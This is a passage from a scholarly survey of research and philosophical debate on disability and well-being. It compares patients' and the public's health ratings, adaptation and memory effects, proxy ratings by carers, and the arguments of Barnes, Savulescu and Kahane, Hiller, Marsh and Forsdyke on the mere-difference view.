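A patient may call a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule out this explanation for the gap in ratings, but they doubted it because some of the same researchers had found in earlier work that the gap grew when the points on the scale were clearly defined. Time trade-off answers are in years of life, which mean the same to everyone, and patients still value their own health more highly than the public values the same condition.

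Ratings of a condition depend partly on what other conditions people see with it. *It Must be Awful for Them* (2006) compared ratings of mild and severe lung disease. Patients and non-patients both rated the two more similarly when they saw each description alone than when they saw it alongside others. This is a reason to distrust small differences between ratings, but because the effect appeared in both groups, it does not explain why patients give higher ratings.

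Response shift, a wider concept, is a change in a person's standards, priorities or idea of quality of life that alters how they answer the same question. Graham and Naci (2021) explain in *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* that such a change could lead people with severe disabilities to overestimate how well they are doing.

Peeters recommends dropping the term because it covers both measurement error and real improvement in a person's life. Suppose a keen hill-walker loses the use of her legs and later rates her life 7 out of 10. If she would once have rated the same life 5, and only her use of the scale has changed, the difference is a measurement error. If she has taken up music and come to care about it more than she cared about walking, her life has improved and the 7 may be accurate.

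Peeters followed people with recent spinal cord injuries and asked them three times to value their own health and an imaginary condition. Their time trade-off values for their own health changed by more than their growing independence could explain, and part of the change was related to how well they said they had adjusted. Their values for the imaginary condition did not change. If they had started to judge all poor health more leniently, both values should have risen.

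In *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status*, De Wit, Busschbach and De Charro seem to find the opposite, since dialysis patients gave imaginary conditions higher values than students did. But students are mostly young, and age may affect how readily people give up years of life. The spinal injury study is the better test because it compares people with themselves, although even the values they gave their own health did not change on the visual analogue scale.

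If adaptation changes patients' lives and not just their answers, there is a good case for giving their ratings more weight. Peeters adds that some conditions are probably harder to adapt to than others, and an agency judging how serious a condition is should take this into account. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of adaptation should count.

### Former patients

If the gap were due only to inexperience, people who had once had a condition would value it as current patients do. *Misremembering colostomies* (Smith and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, and an online sample of 567 members of the public. Surgeons had since reversed the colostomy for 100 of the 195 patients. These former patients gave life with a colostomy much lower time trade-off values than current patients did.

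Former colostomy patients may have rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did because they remembered it as worse than it was. But the two groups may also have differed from the start. People who expect a reversal have less reason to adapt, and those who hate living with a colostomy may be keener to have it reversed. Researchers need ratings from the same people at different times to separate these explanations.

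Peeters had such ratings from people with new colostomies, though not from people after a reversal. The colostomy patients rated their well-being, functioning and health twice, and at the second interview also recalled how they had been at the first. They remembered improving a lot, but their ratings had hardly changed, so they must have remembered their earlier condition as worse than they had said at the time. Peeters thinks they assumed that people get better after surgery and adjusted their memories to fit. They also expected more improvement than they later experienced, the opposite of the healthy people's mistake about dialysis.

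Among these explanations, the focusing illusion and the failure to foresee adaptation have the best support, and faulty memory may help to explain former patients' low values. None of them accounts for the whole gap. Damschroder and colleagues had members of the public do an exercise about adaptation, and participants' ratings on a visual analogue scale rose, but a follow-up study found no such effect on time trade-off values. Peeters gave people fuller descriptions of arthritis, which also made little difference. It is still unclear why correcting the supposed mistakes has so little effect on the values that agencies use.

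### Doctors and relatives

Doctors and relatives know more than the public about life with a disability, and the values they give a condition are sometimes closer to patients' values. In Peeters's arthritis research, patients' partners gave values between those of the patients and the public. In the pooled studies that used a visual analogue scale, professionals' and relatives' values did not differ significantly from patients', while the public's were 0.07 lower.

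Doctors' ratings can agree with patients' on average even when doctors can't tell how a particular patient is doing. *Measurement of quality of life in end-stage renal disease* compared the time trade-off values of 272 dialysis and transplant patients with ratings by their kidney specialists, nurses, and friends or relatives. The correlations were low, some only about 0.22, so that such a rating accounts for about 5% of the variation in patients' values. Observers' misjudgment doesn't fully explain the low correlations, because the patients' own ratings on other scales also matched their time trade-off values poorly.

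Relatives' judgments matter most when a person has difficulty answering for themselves. In *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, Ijezie, Healy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 39 studies and found that adults with Down syndrome rated their own quality of life higher than relatives and carers did. In one study, the adults rated their personal development higher than their carers did, and the carers reported that the adults had trouble making decisions independently. The two groups did not differ on rights.

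It is harder to tell who is right here than in the dialysis study, because nobody recorded these adults' moods through the day. Some people with Down syndrome have difficulty speaking or understanding questions, and their answers may be biased. Carers may be biased too. Many of the mothers in these studies feared that their children would be abused, or worried about who would look after them after their parents died, and these worries may lead a parent to give a low rating to a life that is going well now.

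Carers can also be unaware of parts of a person's life. In another study in the review, adults with Down syndrome named friends and colleagues as important people in their lives, while their relatives were more likely to name paid staff and organisations. Some relatives did not know how close the adults were to people outside the family, or assumed that these people gave them little support.

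## What philosophers conclude from the evidence

Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair rates his life 8 out of 10. A philosopher who counts this against the bad-difference view is assuming that the man answered accurately, that his satisfaction reflects his well-being, and that his life would have gone no better without the disability. If the man had given a low rating instead, a philosopher who counted it in favour of the view would have to assume that the man would still be worse off in a society without ableism.

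Let $W(d,s)$ stand for a person's well-being, where $d$ is 1 with the disability and 0 without it, and $s$ is either the present society $p$ or a fully accommodating one $a$. A survey taken once gives, at best, an estimate of $W(1,p)$. A panel study also has ratings from before the disability, so it can estimate the loss $W(0,p) - W(1,p)$. But the bad-difference view is about a different loss:

$$W(0,a) - W(1,a) > 0$$

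Nobody has observed either of these terms, because no society accommodates disabled people fully. Philosophers also disagree about what full accommodation would require. *Disability and Well-Being* adds that a society could be free of ableism in many ways. The same person might do well in one such society and badly in another, so there may be no single answer to how well that person would fare without ableism.

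Some critics suspect that disabled people exaggerate their happiness in these ratings because they expect others to discount it or want to ward off pity. That might happen in conversation, but it is unlikely to explain the moods that dialysis patients recorded during ordinary days. Most of the philosophical dispute is about what sincere ratings show.

### Which kinds of adaptation make a life better

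*Disability and Well-Being* summarises work by Menzel and colleagues (2002), who distinguish several ways in which people adapt to a disability. People may learn new skills, change their goals, compare themselves with different people, or get used to unpleasant experiences. Any of these could raise a life-satisfaction rating, but theories of well-being differ on which of them improve a person's life.

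If a carpenter loses the use of one hand but learns to work with clamps and makes furniture again, his life improves on any of the main theories of well-being, since he enjoys the work, wants to do it and achieves something. If he stops caring about furniture and is content to watch television, a hedonist will say that he has lost nothing as long as he is as happy as before. A desire theorist may agree, because the carpenter now gets what he wants. An objective-list theorist will say that he has lost an achievement, although his contentment may count for something. Getting used to an ache in the hand helps him on a hedonist view because he suffers less, but it does not enable him to make furniture again.

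The philosopher Daniel Brock (2005) used this distinction to argue that high ratings can hide a loss. He accepted that disabled people may be happy and satisfied with their lives, partly because they adapt. But he thought serious disabilities block some valuable activities and experiences, making a person's life less rich and giving them less control over its course.

Campbell, Nyholm and Walter (2021) replied that the best-known kinds of impairment are compatible in principle with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships. Whether an impairment rules out a good depends largely on how broadly the good is described. A deaf person cannot hear a symphony but can have other aesthetic experiences that are just as rich. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities that a flourishing life requires once included the use of all five senses. Since about 2000 it has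 included only the ability to use "the senses", which a blind or deaf person can do.

This reply shows that disabled people can have the main goods of life, but Brock's claim was that they are likely to have less of them. Someone who can enjoy both sunsets and symphonies still has one if the other becomes unavailable, while a blind person has to rely more on symphonies. *Disability and Well-Being* calls this an argument from "welfare security", on which a disabled person may live just as well but need more effort or luck to do so.

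Survey ratings can't settle how well disabled people's lives go, but their accounts of daily life can help. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes, wrote in 1990 that she ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, had a lover and showed art she made by mouth. She took a blender to restaurants so she could eat with friends. A reader who distrusts reports of happiness can still recognise work, love and friendship in her account.

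### Barnes on trusting disabled people's testimony

Barnes's case for the mere-difference view rests largely on disabled people who say they value being disabled. Critics usually dismiss this testimony by saying that it reflects adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limited options and which are therefore a doubtful guide to their interests. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated the idea with Aesop's fox, which decides that the grapes it cannot reach must be sour.

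Barnes answers that having limited options is not enough to discredit a person's preference. Men cannot become pregnant or breastfeed, yet nobody distrusts a man who says he is happy to be male. The critic can treat the disabled person differently only by assuming that being disabled is worse, which is the point in dispute.

In 2016 the philosophers Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo reviewed Barnes's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and worried that if this argument bars critics from assuming that the preferences are adaptive, it may also bar Barnes from assuming that they aren't. Barnes's assumption is somewhat easier to justify, though, because we normally believe what people tell us about their own lives unless we have a reason for doubt.

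In *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability* (2007), the legal scholars Bagenstos and Schlanger accept that disabled people's views of their lives are "classic adaptive preferences", but they deny that this is enough to set the views aside. They think courts that treat a disabling injury as a tragedy make it harder for people to adjust to it.

Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, also argues that people have often been wrong when they ignored what marginalised groups said about their own lives, as they ignored gay people in the 1950s and transgender people in the 1980s. These errors did serious harm. She concludes that we need very good reasons to decide that disability activists are systematically mistaken, though she does not claim they are infallible, and that a feeling that disability must be bad is not a good enough reason. Non-disabled people predict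 life with a disability poorly, which further supports her argument.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, is sympathetic to Barnes's argument but thinks it proves less than it may seem to. Marsh separates the claim "I value being disabled" from the claims "my disability does not make me worse off" and "disabled people in general are no worse off". Experience is a good guide to what a person values. But a woman deaf from birth has never heard anything, so she cannot know from experience whether she would have been happier as a hearing person. Marsh sees the same limit in his own case. He feels sure he is happier as a philosopher in Minnesota than he would have been as a lawyer in Australia, but doubts he is in a position to know.

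Someone who became deaf as an adult can compare hearing with deafness, so they are better placed to judge than someone who has known only one. But the strain of losing their hearing and learning to live without it may lower their well-being over their whole life, although deafness itself does no lasting harm. Philosophers call such effects "transition costs", and Barnes accepts that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not.

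Disabled people also disagree with one another. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes her bones break easily. She says the disorder itself is not good, however much wisdom or love comes from living with it. He also cites a 2011 survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, in which 58% did not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. That is hardly a sign of general contentment, though it doesn't show how they compared their lives with their lives before paralysis. Marsh complains that Barnes barely discusses such negative testimony.

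If we should believe disabled people who value their disabilities, we should also believe those who hate theirs. Published accounts from either group don't show how common that group's experience is, because the people who write about their disabilities are not a random sample. Testimony is therefore good evidence that disability does not always make a life worse, but surveys are better evidence of how often it does.

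Marsh still thinks that people should trust disabled people's positive testimony more than they do, because widespread distrust would be hard to limit to disabled people. Non-disabled people also adapt to disappointments and overlook much that is bad in their lives, so anyone who dismisses disabled people's contentment as an illusion should have similar doubts about their own.

### Savulescu and Kahane's welfarist account

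Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, object on two grounds to using self-reports in defence of disability. Even if disabled people are as happy as others, they argue, this would show that disability does little harm only if well-being consists purely of pleasure. They also find it hard to see how someone can claim both that disability does not reduce well-being in present society and that prejudice seriously disadvantages disabled people, since such prejudice should lower their well-being.

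Savulescu and Kahane define a disability as a stable physical or psychological property that significantly reduces a person's well-being in given circumstances, not counting any effect of prejudice. It doesn't matter whether the property is normal for human beings. On this definition, poor impulse control may be a worse disability than a missing arm, and deafness is not a disability in a library. Savulescu and Kahane doubt that the most common form of dwarfism does much harm apart from the effects of prejudice. They also accept that hearing could be a disability for a deaf adult whose whole life is built around deafness and who would find the change to hearing painful.

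By definition, every disability is bad for the person who has it, but we cannot tell from the definition alone which conditions are disabilities. To find out whether blindness is one for a particular person, we need a theory of well-being and evidence about how blindness affects that person's life. Savulescu and Kahane expect most of the familiar examples to qualify, but they call this an open question for each condition. Their definition also leaves out only harm caused by prejudice. An inaccessible building can exclude people without anyone being prejudiced, so the definition could count the resulting harm as part of the disability, whereas Barnes would blame it on ableism.

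Equal happiness between disabled and non-disabled people would be some evidence of equal well-being on any of the main theories, so Savulescu and Kahane's claim that it would matter only to a hedonist is too strong. Desire theorists can treat satisfaction as a sign that people are getting what they want. Objective-list theorists often put happiness on the list, though they could still point to other losses. Savulescu and Kahane themselves say that the main theories largely agree about what makes a life go well, because relationships and achievements also tend to make people happy.

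Barnes's 2016 reply to a later paper by the same two philosophers is more relevant to the objection about prejudice. Barnes writes that a mere-difference view is compatible with disability tending to make people's lives worse in present society. Someone who takes this position is not claiming that disabled people already fare equally well, so the conflict disappears. But they can no longer use equal ratings as evidence, and they need some other reason to think the present gap would close in a just society.

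Barnes argues that having more options or abilities does not reliably make a life better. Nobody assumes that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a better life than the rest of us because he has more physical ability. Barnes, who has limited mobility, says that she would be at a disadvantage in running and lifting in any society, but denies that such disadvantages are systematically connected with lower well-being overall. Her argument weakens the inference that losing abilities makes a life worse, but it only indirectly supports using happiness as a guide to well-being, because a person who reports being happy may still have lost something else of value.

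Both sides also appeal to moral judgments that don't depend on surveys. Kahane and Savulescu argue that a pregnant woman would act wrongly if she took a drug she knew would make her child deaf and blind, and that the harm of disability best explains why. Barnes agrees that it would be wrong but gives other reasons, such as unjustified interference in someone else's life. Anyone who already thinks disability is harmful will probably prefer Kahane and Savulescu's explanation, so the example is unlikely to change many minds.

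### Hiller's reading of the surveys

Hiller checked the research behind the mere-difference view, starting with Barnes's two main sources. One is a 1999 review of adaptation by Frederick and Loewenstein, which has only half a page on disability. Its best evidence is Schulz and Decker's study of spinal cord injury, which counts against the claim that disabled people are as satisfied with their lives as nondisabled people. The other is an article by Bagenstos and Schlanger, from which Barnes quotes the statement that people who acquire disabilities typically have little or no permanent loss of enjoyment of life.

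Hiller objects that the three papers cited for that statement do not support it. One mainly shows that most disabled people live good lives, and another covers only spinal cord injury. The third is Mehnert and colleagues' American survey, in which disabled people were much more likely than others to be dissatisfied. Hiller's criticism needs a small correction here, because Bagenstos and Schlanger cite that paper for the earlier studies it collects, which found equal satisfaction. However, their footnote omits the survey's own contrary result.

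Hiller then searched for general comparisons of disabled and non-disabled people published since 2000, and for studies of particular conditions. Nearly all the general comparisons found lower well-being among disabled people. Of 20 studies of particular conditions, he classed 14 as evidence against the mere-difference view, four as evidence for it and two as unclear.

That count is at best a rough guide. One of the four favourable studies found that people with schizophrenia had a good quality of life overall, but did not show that it was as good as other people's. One of the 14 unfavourable studies found high rates of depression and anxiety among people with multiple sclerosis, but did not compare well-being directly. Lower well-being in present society is also compatible with the mere-difference view, as Barnes says, so the important question is why the gap exists.

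Hiller thinks the gap in well-being is probably not all due to ableism. In multiple sclerosis and rheumatoid arthritis, for example, pain and poor sleep lower people's quality of life, and better treatment by society would probably not remove them entirely. He restated his conclusions in *How Disability Affects Well-being*, a 2025 post on the Blog of the APA, which says more firmly that ableism cannot account for the whole gap. In both works he adds that disabled people typically live good lives, and he criticises the philosopher Peter Singer for relying on negative stereotypes instead of the research.

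Part of Hiller's disagreement with Barnes is about what it means for a disability to make someone worse off "by itself", a question that surveys cannot settle. Suppose a devoted runner loses the use of her legs and is miserable because she can no longer run. Hiller counts this as an effect of the disability, since everyone has some preferences and society did not cause the loss. One could instead say that the disability harmed her only in combination with her love of running, since it would not have harmed someone who disliked sport. Bagenstos and Schlanger similarly separate pain from disability itself. They attribute most of any lasting loss of enjoyment to pain and lost opportunities, and say that nothing inherent in disability is responsible.

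Campbell and Stramondo raised a more general doubt in a 2017 paper that Hiller quotes. We usually cannot know how a disabled person's life would have gone without the disability, since she might have flourished or been hit by a bus. They concluded that we cannot truthfully generalise about whether disabilities tend to have good or bad effects.

Hiller replies with an analogy to smoking. If two people smoke the same number of cigarettes, only one may get lung cancer, but researchers can still discover that smoking causes cancer by comparing large groups and allowing for other differences. The reply works for the average effect of disability in present society, which researchers can estimate from panel studies without knowing what would have happened to any one person. It is weaker for a society without ableism, because researchers could observe both smokers and non-smokers, but nobody has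 observed disabled people living in such a society.

Campbell and Stramondo agree with Hiller more than this exchange suggests. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they accepted that a disabled person would probably have lower well-being than a similar non-disabled person even without ableism. They mentioned the hardship of becoming disabled, conditions that get steadily worse, and diseases such as infantile Tay-Sachs, which causes great suffering. They thought Barnes could also accept this modest claim, and proposed defining the bad-difference view more narrowly to exclude it, which would keep the mere-difference view defensible partly by having it rule out less.

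Barnes returned to the surveys in a later book, *Health Problems* (2023), which examines the empirical research carefully. According to Hiller, who read the proofs and discussed them with her, Barnes said that *The Minority Body* would have benefited from more attention to that research. Barnes is still more doubtful than Hiller that the studies converge, because of problems with their methods, but Hiller reports that the two agree on more than they disagree about.

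### Pain and the spread of outcomes

Forsdyke (2025), in *Well-Being, Pain and the Mere-Difference View of Disability*, argues that chronic pain is a clear counterexample to the claim that disability in general is a mere difference. Barnes had pointed out that being female can also involve pain without being bad overall. Forsdyke replies that such pain does not define what it is to be female, whereas for some disabled people chronic pain is the disability.

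A defender might say that pain can be part of an identity a person values. Barnes quotes the activist LaSpina, who is proud of being disabled "with whatever pain there is". But the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer has written that he would give anything, even some years of his life, for a treatment for his chronic pain. Forsdyke adds that the benefits of being disabled do not grow with the pain. Someone whose pain is usually 2 out of 10 can take part in disability culture as fully as someone whose pain is 9, so at some level the pain will probably outweigh the benefits.

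One could also separate pain from disability and say that only the pain is bad. This works best where treatment can remove the pain and leave the rest of the condition, which doctors cannot yet do for everyone with chronic pain. A last defence is that nobody can predict whether a given person's disability will turn out well or badly. Forsdyke answers that something can tend to be bad despite exceptions, just as winning the lottery is generally good although it ruins some winners.

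The argument is a weaker objection to Barnes than it first appears, because she allows that some particular disabilities may be bad differences. But it does make it less clear what we gain by calling disability as a whole a mere difference. Forsdyke rejects both labels for the whole category and would judge each disability, and sometimes each person's case, separately.

*Disability and Well-Being*, which dates from 2026, takes a similar position. Its authors conclude that the effects of most disabilities vary widely from person to person, around an average that is often somewhat negative in the world as it is. They also warn that an average can mislead. Suppose that one disability costs everyone who has it 1 unit of well-being, while another costs 2% of people 50 units and the rest nothing. The average loss is the same, since

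$$0.02 \times 50 = 1$$

but with the second disability 98% of people are no worse off. A negative average therefore doesn't show that a disability makes most people's lives worse, and a small one can conceal a disaster for a few.

Philosophers disagree about whether the average would still be negative without ableism. The entry suggests reducing the guesswork by asking how disabled people would fare in a society that met only the minimum that justice requires, since people who disagree about an ideal society may still agree on that minimum. A defender of the mere-difference view could then argue that any remaining harm would disappear in a society that did more.
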